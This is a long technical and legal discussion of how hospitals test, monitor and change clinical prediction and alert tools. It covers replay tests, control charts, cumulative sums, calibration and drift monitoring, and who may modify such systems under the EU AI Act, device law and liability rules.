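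If one patient in 1,000 has a particular code, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When a mapping changes, choosing cases to replay that cover every affected code is safer than sampling at random. The cases should include recent ones. A replay of old records would have missed the amiodarone fault, because those records still contained the old drug code. The replay should also start from the original records rather than from inputs that the old mapping has already translated.

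With a language model, the replay also has to allow for variation between identical runs. At a hospital system in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered questions about patients' sepsis care. Repeated runs agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but 98.9% of the time on whether a patient had refused treatment and 86.4% on whether there was an infection. A single tolerance for all questions would be too loose for some and too strict for others.

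Passing the replay test only means that the software did what the operator asked. A correction to 5% can pass even if the true prevalence is 10%. A silent trial tests more, because the system runs on current patients without showing its results to staff. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of such a trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. The Bern hospital used both methods after it moved to a new data system in 2024 and had to redo its mapping. The team tested the models on past patients from the new system, then ran them silently for a short time before the trial of live alerts began.

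### Counting alerts

Faults that appear after a change goes live are easiest to notice in alert counts. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, plotted how often 226 alert rules fired at a hospital in Portland, Oregon. The data ran from January 2010 to July 2015, according to the thesis behind the paper (Kassakian, 2016, *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions*). An expert picked out 21 rules with unusual patterns. The researchers then checked edit dates, work logs and change notices and talked to staff. They confirmed four malfunctions, found harmless explanations for eight patterns, and could not explain the other nine.

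| Alert | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use the order set for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | A new drug list contained the real drug instead of the placeholder that triggered the alert | From 60–100 alerts a month to fewer than 10 |
| Give the flu vaccine before discharge | Nobody switched the alert back on for the season | No alerts in two winters |
| Record the height of cancer patients | The hospital discontinued the department code that the rule used | No alerts |
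| Prescribe a drug for coronary artery disease | Someone edited the list of drugs that satisfy the rule | Alerts at least doubled |

Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of these faults before the study. In the last case, alerts began to increase on the day the list was edited. The new list accepted more drugs, so the number of alerts should have fallen, and the staff involved could not explain why it rose. Replaying a few hundred cases before the edit would probably have revealed the problem. The hospital's software overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it, which made the causes harder to trace years later. The supplier offered a way to keep old versions, but the hospital wasn't using it.

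The researchers also tested control charts, which separate unusual counts from ordinary variation. For a count with a steady average, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of that average, and a control chart usually sets limits three standard deviations above and below it. An alert that fires 80 times in an average month should therefore stay between about 53 and 107. Kassakian and colleagues added three tests for smaller, lasting changes, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average.

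The charts were usable for 154 rules and flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had considered unusual. The paper reports this as a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, but these figures compare the charts with one expert's judgment rather than with confirmed faults. Only three of the 62 rules had a confirmed malfunction. The true number may be higher, because nobody investigated the 44 flagged rules that the expert had thought normal.

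Monitoring many rules produces false alarms. Even if nothing is wrong, checking 226 rules every month against three-sigma limits would produce about seven a year, and the extra tests would add more. The study confirmed only four malfunctions in about five and a half years. Staff who investigate every signal will spend most of their time on chance variation, so they need a quick way to check whether a setting or code changed on the date of the signal.

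Audit trails can reveal problems even when nothing in the software has changed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, between January and June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, in which staff dismiss an alert without acting on it. Eight were stable, and three had risen sharply.

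One of those three alerts warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Most of its overrides came from one site. A technical group found no error in the rule and no change to the system. Interviews suggested other causes. The increase in overrides had begun around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The alert was also appearing to bedside nurses, many of them new, who saw infection surveillance as someone else's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to infection control staff instead. The settings record was still useful because it let the team stop looking for a faulty edit.

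Ranking alerts by overrides helps find annoying ones but can easily miss ones that aren't firing. Alert counts are also a poor guide to prevalence. At the 5% hospital with a cutoff of 0.30, 400 patients trigger about 11 alerts a month. If prevalence rises to 7.5%, they trigger about 14, but the count already varies by about three from month to month by chance.

### Monthly limits and cumulative sums

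The hospital could detect that rise from recorded outcomes. With 400 patients a month and a prevalence of 5%, it expects 20 cases a month, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4

The upper three-sigma limit is 20 + 3 × 4.4, or about 33 cases, so a month with 34 or more raises an alarm. At a prevalence of 7.5%, the expected number is 30 and the chance of reaching 34 in any one month is about 25%, so the hospital would wait four months on average for an alarm. Until then the tool would underestimate every patient's risk, showing 30%, for example, for a patient whose true risk is 40%.

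A monthly limit ignores everything that happened before the current month. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. The hospital chooses a reference value halfway between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 25. Each month it does the following:

1. Subtract 25 from the number of cases.
2. Add the result to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
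4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 10.

In a normal month the subtraction usually gives a negative number, so the running total stays near zero. After the rise, the total grows by about five a month. If the hospital has 28, 30 and 29 cases in three successive months, the total goes from 3 to 8 to 12 and triggers an alarm in the third month, even though none of the monthly counts is near 34.

| Months since prevalence rose to 7.5% | Chance that the monthly limit has caught it | Chance that the cumulative sum has caught it |
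|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 19% |
| 2 | 44% | 55% |
| 3 | 58% | 78% |
| 4 | 68% | 89% |

The cumulative sum takes 2.7 months on average to detect the fault, compared with four for the monthly limit. With these limits, each method would raise a false alarm only once in several decades. The monthly limit is slightly more likely to detect the fault in the first month and is better at catching a sudden large one, so many organisations would want both.

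Either method can monitor calibration as well as prevalence. The hospital adds up the probabilities the tool gave that month's patients and compares the number of actual cases with that total instead of with a fixed 20. A month with unusually old patients then doesn't raise an alarm if the tool gave them higher risks.

Cumulative sums are common in monitoring research, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions several uses with medical images. But they depend on a good baseline. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used one to track the gap in AUROC between male and female patients over successive 18-day periods. The sum briefly passed its warning level of four standard deviations (0.231 against a limit of 0.225) and then fell. The researchers suspect that small patient numbers caused the spike. They had also estimated the normal variation from only two periods,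 which is too few for a reliable standard deviation.

### Rolling calibration curves

Because totals can hide errors at particular levels of risk, a hospital can also draw a calibration curve for its most recent patients and redraw it regularly:

1. Take the latest 2,000 patients whose outcomes are complete.
2. Sort them by predicted risk and divide them into groups.
3. Compare the average prediction in each group with the share who had the condition.
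4. Next month, add the new patients, drop the oldest, and repeat.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* explains that a short window follows changes quickly but may contain too few patients, while a long one reacts slowly. The study used 2,000 patients to update its model. At the hospital with 400 patients a month, a window of that size covers five months. One month after prevalence rises to 7.5%, the window's average is still only 5.5%. The window contains about 100 cases, so ten groups would have about ten cases each and a lot of random variation. Four or five groups would give a steadier curve, and the cumulative sum will usually detect an overall change sooner.

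A calibration curve that looks good overall can hide poor calibration in a small group. Noori and colleagues examined 2.9 million predictions that an Epic model made about whether patients in New York would miss their appointments. For evening appointments, the average prediction was 32%, but patients missed 59% of them. Those appointments made up 0.07% of the data, so a curve for the whole health system would not have shown the problem. The researchers could find it because the log included the time and department of each appointment. These details also showed that the evening clinics offered a very different mix of services.

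### Comparing input monitoring with performance monitoring

Inputs are available at once, while outcomes may take months, so monitoring inputs is tempting. A common measure of change is the population stability index (PSI). For an input divided into categories or ranges,

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means the distribution is stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 means moderate change, and a higher value means large change. If half the stroke codes stop matching, so that the share of patients with a recorded stroke falls from 20% to 10%, the PSI is only 0.08, although the tool now underestimates the risk of half the stroke patients.

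The index can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day periods of monitoring and found frequent false alarms from the PSI in batches of fewer than about 200 cases. This is expected mathematically, because with ten ranges, random variation alone pushes the index above 0.1 in about 35% of batches of 100 but in under 2% of batches of 200. In the simulations, requiring stronger evidence for each alarm to allow for the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) greatly reduced false alarms, but the detectors then often missed real changes.

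Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of monitoring at an emergency department in Western Australia. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, they built a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether a patient would be admitted, then applied it unchanged to 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

| Measure | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023 |
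|---|---|---|
| PSI for the patient's main complaint | reference period | Above 0.25 in all but one quarter |
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 on average |
| Average calibration error | 1.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Average error in beds needed per day | 0.04 | 7.4 |

A manager watching only AUROC would have thought the model was improving. The PSI triggered a warning in almost every quarter, so it couldn't have shown when the predictions got worse, which was mostly between 2020 and 2022. The calibration error and the bed count showed the problem directly. Some of the increase in both may reflect error that was there from the start, because the 2016–2017 figures come from the data used to build the model and may understate it.

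Input monitoring looks better in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*. The researchers raised every reading from patients' glucose sensors by 20 mg/dL, as a badly adjusted sensor might. Their measure of input change rose to 21 standard deviations above its normal level. The model's sensitivity fell significantly, but its AUROC did not drop notably. In this case, an input monitor would have detected a dangerous fault that an AUROC monitor would have missed.

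A change in an input does harm only if the model depends on that input and the change makes its predictions less accurate. A team studying a risk model in the US Veterans Health Administration considered both how much each input had shifted and how strongly it affected the prediction, then retrained the model without the suspect inputs and measured the drift again (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*). *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) frames monitoring as a test of whether the model's running error has risen too far above its level under normal conditions, so a harmless change in inputs should not raise an alarm.

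An input alarm is a good reason for an operator to check the mapping and recent changes, but a poor reason to change the prevalence setting. *Validation is not enough* adds simple operational checks, such as the share of missing inputs and how late the data arrive. These are easy to monitor and would reveal a lost code more directly than an index of the whole distribution.

### AEGIS and the fixed reference

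*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026) proposes automatic rules for deciding what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. The rules are mainly for manufacturers that retrain their models, but some would also suit a hospital that changes settings.

The rules for releasing a new version are separate from those for monitoring the version already in use. Depending on its fitness for release, a new version can be approved, conditionally approved, sent for clinical review or rejected. If the version in use is no longer safe, the system raises an alarm. A new version can therefore be approved while the old one is under alarm, which would be a good reason to switch quickly.

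AEGIS tests every new version on the same stored cases with known outcomes, called the Golden dataset. In a demonstration on sepsis, the first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. The rules reject any version below 65% and require a clinical review of any version more than 1.5 percentage points below the first. A later version at 70.2% therefore went to review, although it was above the minimum. Comparing each version only with the previous one would be less safe, because ten changes that each lowered sensitivity by one point would all pass despite a total drop of ten points.

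A hospital can use the same idea by running a fixed set of local cases through every new combination of settings, but it should be careful about copying the sensitivity rule. In the earlier example, correctly updating the prevalence while leaving the cutoff at 0.30 lowers sensitivity from 65% to 26%, so AEGIS's rule would reject the change. Rejecting it is right if the hospital wanted to keep its sensitivity rather than its balance of harms.

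Afdideh and colleagues constructed most of the difficult sepsis tests themselves, for example by corrupting 25,000 records. They acknowledge that such tests confirm that the rules work as written, but not that AEGIS would detect real faults. One test, however, used a real difference between two hospitals. It compared the distributions of 34 inputs and combined the results into a drift score, with a warning at 0.30.

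| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Batches from the second hospital that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

With 100 patients, the score separated the two hospitals perfectly but never reached the warning level. The drift detector had the same problem as a risk model with good discrimination but a badly placed cutoff. A hospital with 400 patients a month might have to combine two months of data or lower the warning level. The detector raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

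The drift score is also calculated only from inputs. If a new treatment halved the death rate among patients with the same inputs as before, the score would stay at zero while the model's predictions became far too high. The Golden dataset wouldn't reveal this either, because its outcomes date from before the new treatment.

### Late outcomes and alerts that change them

A monitor that relies on outcomes can't detect a change until those outcomes are known. If a model predicts death within six months, a cumulative sum that needs 2.7 months of data will raise its alarm nearly nine months after the change. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues that hospitals should also shorten the delay between noticing poor calibration and updating the model, since patients get wrong predictions until the update.

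Counting patients before their follow-up is complete underestimates prevalence, because those not yet diagnosed are counted as healthy. If prevalence rises from 5% to 7.5% but a quarter of diagnoses arrive after the count, the measured prevalence will be only about 5.6%, which hides most of the rise. The hospital should count only patients whose follow-up is complete, and monitor inputs, alert rates and replay test results in the meantime.

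A successful alert can also make the tool look worse. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using a model in practice changes the relation between its inputs and the outcome. Suppose the tool predicts a complication that doctors can prevent, in the 5% hospital with the cutoff at 0.083. Among 10,000 patients, it alerts for 326 of the 500 who would have the complication. If treatment prevents a third of those 326 cases, the records look like this:

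| | Without treatment after alerts | With treatment after alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the complication | 500 | 391 |
| Alerts followed by the complication | 20% | 14% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 65% | 56% |

The predictions are still correct for untreated patients. But an operator who recalibrated on these outcomes would lower every probability, the tool would alert for fewer patients, and some of the prevented complications would return. One clue is that the predictions appear too high only for patients who triggered an alert, and only since the alerts went live. The log therefore has to record which patients triggered an alert and what staff did next.

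Alerts can also increase the recorded number of cases by prompting more tests. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in the comparison periods. A high lactate value is part of the definition of circulatory failure there, so more testing could lead to more recorded failures. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarm may not have caused the extra tests, since doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

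The most reliable way to separate these effects is to compare similar patients with and without alerts. The Bern hospital was already doing this in a randomised trial in which intensive care units switched between periods with and without alerts. Such a comparison is easy to justify while the benefit is uncertain, but once a hospital believes that the alerts save lives, it is much harder to defend withholding them from some patients to improve monitoring.

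### When repeated edits hide drift

Small, repeated corrections can also keep a hospital from noticing drift. Suppose staff compare predictions with outcomes every quarter and adjust the prevalence setting until the average predicted risk matches the observed rate, and each quarter the odds of the outcome have risen by 10%. With 1,200 patients and about 60 cases a quarter, a change of that size is within normal variation, so each adjustment looks routine.

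After eight quarters, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.1⁸, or 2.1, and the prevalence setting has gone from 5% to 10%. The displayed probabilities have matched the outcomes reasonably well throughout, and nothing in the quarterly reports has looked unusual. The condition may have become twice as common, or a code may have gradually disappeared from the records as patients with the old version left. In the second case, the corrections have raised everyone's predicted risk to make up for an input that only some patients have lost.

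If the hospital has kept the raw scores, it can recalculate two years of predictions with the original prevalence and plot them on one chart. On that chart, the gap between predictions and outcomes grows steadily instead of returning to zero each quarter. Checking the raw scores of patients with particular conditions can show whether the model's inputs have changed. If the hospital has kept only the displayed probabilities, it can still undo each correction, as long as the settings record is complete and the software did not round the probabilities too much.

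The cumulative sum should run on these recalculated predictions too. If staff restart it after every edit, it never has more than three months of evidence. *Validation is not enough* similarly kept the cutoffs set at deployment throughout the study so that results from different periods were comparable. A hospital can still change the cutoff it uses for patients if it also calculates the results the original cutoff would have given.

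## Who may change the settings and when validation must be repeated

A hospital may have no right to make some changes to a tool, even if it records every one. European Union law addresses this directly and American law does so in part. The rules reflect a disagreement about whether the developer or the operator is better placed to decide.

### Three positions on who should decide

One position is that only the developer should change a validated system. The developer is usually the only party that can test a new combination of settings on thousands of cases from several hospitals. It also hears about faults from all its customers, so it can fix a problem for all of them after one reports it. Hospitals' own edits can do damage, like the one that stopped the lead-test reminder in Boston for over two years.

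But locking the settings does not preserve the validated performance. The amiodarone alert failed because the drug's code changed while the rule stayed the same. A tool whose built-in prevalence is too high for a hospital will keep overestimating risk there until someone is allowed to correct it. The hospital could report the problem and stop using the tool until the developer fixes it, which works if the developer responds quickly. If the fix takes six months, the hospital must either use wrong probabilities or go without the tool.

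The opposite position is that operators must adapt a system because they know their patients. They have the outcome data, and they know which patients doctors refer and how staff use the codes. No single cutoff from the developer would have suited all four health systems that used Epic's newer sepsis model. Choosing a cutoff also requires a judgment about harm, and a software company has no special authority to make it.

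But many operators can't test their own changes. The two rural hospitals in the Tennessee study had far too few patients to meet the guidelines for recalibrating even one score. A short-staffed ward might also raise a cutoff to reduce nuisance alerts, and few people would notice the extra missed cases. Supporters of local changes can reply that small hospitals need help with testing, for example from a regional network, and that estimating one constant takes far fewer patients than retraining a model. These replies address the shortage of data better than the ward's conflict of interest, which is a reason for someone outside the ward to approve each change.

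The third position lets operators change settings within limits that the developer has tested. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's book *Software as a Medical Device*, gives the example of a hospital that starts recording two more blood measurements and retrains its sepsis model to use them. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device because it has already shown that the measurements work as inputs and has described how to do the training. The book calls the tested limits a change envelope. Within them, the manufacturer guarantees the device's safety and performance, for example a minimum sensitivity and specificity.

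A developer can test a decision-support system only on the cases it has. It can show that a prevalence setting works from 2% to 40% on those cases, but it can't show that sick patients at every hospital resemble them. Testing settings one at a time can also miss problems that occur only when settings are combined, and five settings with four values each have 1,024 combinations. The developer could require each hospital to pass an acceptance test on its own patients, which would catch large failures. However, a small hospital would have too few cases to confirm that the system meets a guaranteed minimum sensitivity.

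Tested limits still seem the best of the three arrangements for prevalence and cutoffs. The developer can run stored cases through the whole range, and the operator supplies the local prevalence or the judgment about harm. Limits are less useful for code mappings, which differ at every hospital, so the operator has to do much of the testing itself, whoever formally approves the change.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

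The EU's AI Act comes closest to the third position. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices and systems that select job applicants. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements that include risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

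Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces, defines a substantial modification. A change to a system already on the market or in service is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

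The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Under Article 25, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 84*, an operator also becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that licenses a general chatbot and turns it into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of that tool.

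Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. For a hospital, this could mean producing technical documentation for a model it did not build. The original provider must supply information and reasonable technical access. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, cites EU product guidance under which the new provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. CERRE also finds that the Act does not directly require the operator to tell the original provider about a modification, so the provider may not know about it.

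Foreseen changes are exempt because the assessment has already considered how the system behaves after them. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. The exemption covers only what was assessed. If a developer assessed a prevalence field from 2% to 40%, a hospital that enters 60% can't rely on the exemption.

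The provider therefore has what CERRE calls a strategic choice about how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad assessment takes more work before the first sale but leaves customers free to adjust the system. A narrow one is easier to complete, but customers who adapt the system may have to assess it themselves.

A test that examines one change at a time can miss the combined effect of many small changes. The hospital that moved its assumed prevalence from 5% to 10% over eight quarters never made an adjustment that looked important. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether many minor updates have together become substantial. It also warns against reading the rule so broadly that organisations stop improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, are among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's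 series, although CERRE says its work is academically independent.

### The employer that adjusts a ranking

CERRE gives an example of a local change in which a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the main version of the example, the retailer also uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification unless the changes were anticipated in the initial assessment.

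In a harder version of this case, the personnel department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cutoff, using the vendor's configuration screen. The scoring weights set how much each criterion counts towards an applicant's total, and are separate from the weights the model learned in training. The code and training data stay the same, but CERRE notes that the system's risk profile may change.

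The two adjustments have different effects. Suppose the system scores two applicants out of ten for sales experience and for weekend availability.

| Applicant | Experience | Availability | Total with weights of 70% and 30% | Total with weights of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Lowering the cutoff can only add people to the shortlist, while changing the scoring weights can also remove them. With a cutoff of 7, the old weights select only applicant A and the new ones select only applicant B. Lowering the cutoff to 6 selects both under either set of weights. If parents of young children are less often free at weekends, the new weights could also reduce their share of the shortlist.

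CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. It lists the case among those that official guidance should clarify, and says that a sufficiently broad initial assessment might cover it.

The Act's test is whether the vendor foresaw the adjustments in its conformity assessment. The configuration screen shows only that the vendor expected customers to make adjustments. If the vendor assessed the ranking with availability weighted at up to 70% and cutoffs as low as 6, the retailer's change is exempt. If it assessed only the default settings, and the new ones noticeably change which groups reach the shortlist, there is a good argument that the retailer has become the provider. The screen doesn't show which settings were assessed, so the retailer should ask the vendor to state the assessed limits in writing.

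Setting parameters does not by itself make an organisation a provider. In *Label Me This* (2026), the American law firm Jones Walker infers from the European Commission's guidelines on AI transparency that a company that sets a system's parameters is probably a deployer. The guidelines describe a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. They are about labelling AI-generated content, so they offer only indirect support for treating ordinary adjustments as part of using a system.

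The Commission must also publish guidelines on substantial modification. It had not done so as of July 2026, according to Ampovska's *From user to manufacturer*, a legal study of hospitals that modify medical AI.

### Dates, logs and medical devices

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

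The EU AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date until someone significantly changes their design (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Entering a figure in an existing field probably doesn't change a system's design, though the regulation's recitals give no examples of settings. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities, which matters for public hospitals.

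Once the rules apply, a high-risk system must automatically record events, including those that help identify a substantial modification (Article 12). The operator must use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26). Logs kept for only six months would not have let a hospital trace the cause of the amiodarone fault, which lasted more than three years. The provider must also monitor the system's performance after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on this, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

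Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The final agreement did not adopt the European Parliament's proposal to move them out of the Act's main high-risk regime, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The Commission can exempt devices from particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 it also proposed making device law the main framework and applying only limited parts of the AI Act to medical devices, so the rules could change again before August 2028.

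Hospitals should not wait until then, because device law already covers modifications and has a lower threshold. Ampovska explains that under device law, anyone who modifies a device so that its compliance "may be affected" takes on a manufacturer's obligations, whereas the AI Act requires an actual effect on compliance or a new purpose. The exceptions listed in device law cover translated product information and new outer packaging, but not software settings. According to the RAPS chapter, an EU hospital that significantly changes a device for its own use becomes an in-house manufacturer and must reassess the device before using it on patients.

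The two laws may also treat a planned change differently. EU guidance from June 2025 confirms that changes assessed in advance are not substantial modifications under the AI Act, but Ampovska reports that the guidance leaves open whether they require a new assessment under device law.

### Planned changes in the United States

American device rules deal mainly with changes by manufacturers. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 allows for changes that differ between hospitals, but a hospital can't use the manufacturer's plan to authorise its own changes.

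The FDA's guidance on decision-support software covers which programs count as medical devices, based on what they do. One condition for staying outside device regulation is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The guidance does not specify when a hospital must repeat validation after changing a setting.

Federal certification rules for health-record software are more relevant to the operator. The version adopted in 2024 requires certified products to let designated users configure decision support. These users must also be able to record and change descriptions of how a predictive tool was developed and tested. A hospital could use these descriptions to document a local change, but the rules set no threshold for validating the tool again. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirements for these descriptions.

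### Liability for the final configuration

A hospital that modifies a tool may be liable if the tool harms a patient, even if the hospital was careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a patient has to show that a defect caused the harm but not that anyone was negligent. A hospital counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Ampovska argues that this places the risk on the party with the most control over the system's final safety configuration.

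Ampovska gives the example of a hospital that retrains a lung-cancer detector on 5,000 local scans because it is worried about how well the tool works for elderly patients. Six months later, the retrained model misses a nodule in a 72-year-old, whose cancer progresses. In Ampovska's analysis, the hospital is now the manufacturer. It could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected, but in this example the defect is a bias introduced by the retraining. A real court would first have to establish that the retraining introduced such a bias. One missed nodule would not be enough to show this, because a model retrained on elderly patients may well miss fewer of their nodules than the original did.

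It is less clear how the directive applies to settings. According to Ampovska, a hospital can become a manufacturer by actually transforming the product, but not by using an unaltered product for an unapproved purpose. Ampovska's examples of a possible modification include overriding safety parameters, so changing some settings may qualify.

The modification must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the level of risk. Read literally, this condition could cover almost any new cutoff. Lowering a cutoff, for example, reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, so one risk rises even if another falls. The European Justice Forum raised a related objection to Germany's draft law, arguing that only significant increases in risk should count. Without a limit of this kind, a hospital could become a manufacturer by changing a cutoff even if the change made the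 system safer overall.

Liability depends largely on what the manufacturer has authorised. If its instructions tell hospitals to enter their own prevalence, the change is probably within the manufacturer's control, and it would remain liable for a defect such as software that applies the correction twice. Ampovska notes that making an integration technically possible does not amount to control under the directive. A hospital that used an undocumented field would therefore have much less protection. Even with an authorised field, a hospital that entered a careless guess could face a negligence claim under national law.

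Good records can help the hospital's defence. If a replay test shows that the original settings would also have missed the patient, this is evidence that the fault was in a part of the system the hospital did not affect.

Under Australian law, the doctor may bear much of the risk. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, describes a hypothetical tool that draws on an outside drug database. The database lists drugs that are both alpha- and beta-blockers in a separate category, but the tool's engineer assumes they also appear under beta-blockers. An alert therefore recommends a beta-blocker for a patient already taking one, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies. Prictor concludes that a court would probably find the doctor in breach of duty, because decision support is meant to assist a doctor's judgment and the doctor could have checked the medication record.

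Prictor leaves the hospital's own liability aside. The argument against the doctor is also much weaker when a fault stops an alert from appearing. A doctor can question a recommendation on the screen, but has no reason to suspect that an unmatched code has suppressed one. Whoever controls the mapping table can find that kind of fault far more easily.

### A prevalence, a code mapping and an outcome definition

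The legally safest change an operator can make is to enter the local prevalence in a field the developer supplies. If the developer assessed a range of values and the local figure falls within it, the change is not a substantial modification under the AI Act. Sensitivity may still fall sharply if the cutoff stays the same. The Act requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, but if they give figures only for the original prevalence, an operator could follow the instructions exactly and still have a tool whose accuracy differs from those figures. A developer that offers a prevalence field should therefore publish error rates for a range of prevalences and explain what to do with the cutoff.

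The change may also affect other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a tool that estimates surgical risk passes its result to a ward monitor from a different vendor, and the monitor sets tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients. CERRE considers an update by the first tool's provider, but a new prevalence could have the same effect. If the high-risk class starts at 30%, a patient whose displayed risk falls from 30% to 8.3% would get looser alarm limits, even though the monitor's own settings haven't changed. The hospital needs to test the two systems together.

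Merging codes is legally riskier if the mapping table is part of the system. Suppose the hospital edits the table so that mild and severe kidney disease share one code. The developer probably did not assess this merger, and in the earlier example it more than doubled the odds for patients with mild disease. If the merger affects the system's compliance with the accuracy requirement, the hospital becomes the provider. It is safest to have the developer test and approve the new table first.

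If the records department instead merges the codes in the hospital's own database, the same patients get the same wrong risk estimates. But it is doubtful whether this changes the AI system, so the rule on substantial modification may not apply. The hospital would still have to monitor the tool and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure that they are relevant and representative.

Whether a new outcome definition changes the system's intended purpose depends on how the hospital uses it. If staff only start counting sepsis from confirmed diagnoses in their quarterly reports, the system and its purpose stay the same. If the hospital recalibrates the tool to the new definition and tells doctors that it now predicts confirmed sepsis, it may have changed the intended purpose. The RAPS chapter treats a similar step as significant. In its example, a hospital trains a general tool for reading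 genetic tests to perform especially well on COVID-19 tests, and this more specific performance claim requires stronger evidence.

Whether or not the law requires a new assessment, the hospital needs new evidence about whatever the change has affected.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in a supplied field | How well the tool ranks the same patients | Error rates at the cutoff, and average predicted risk against local outcomes |
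| Merged code mapping | Scores of patients without the merged codes | Scores, calibration and missed cases among patients with those codes |
| New outcome definition | Which patients get an alert | Every measure that compares predictions with outcomes |
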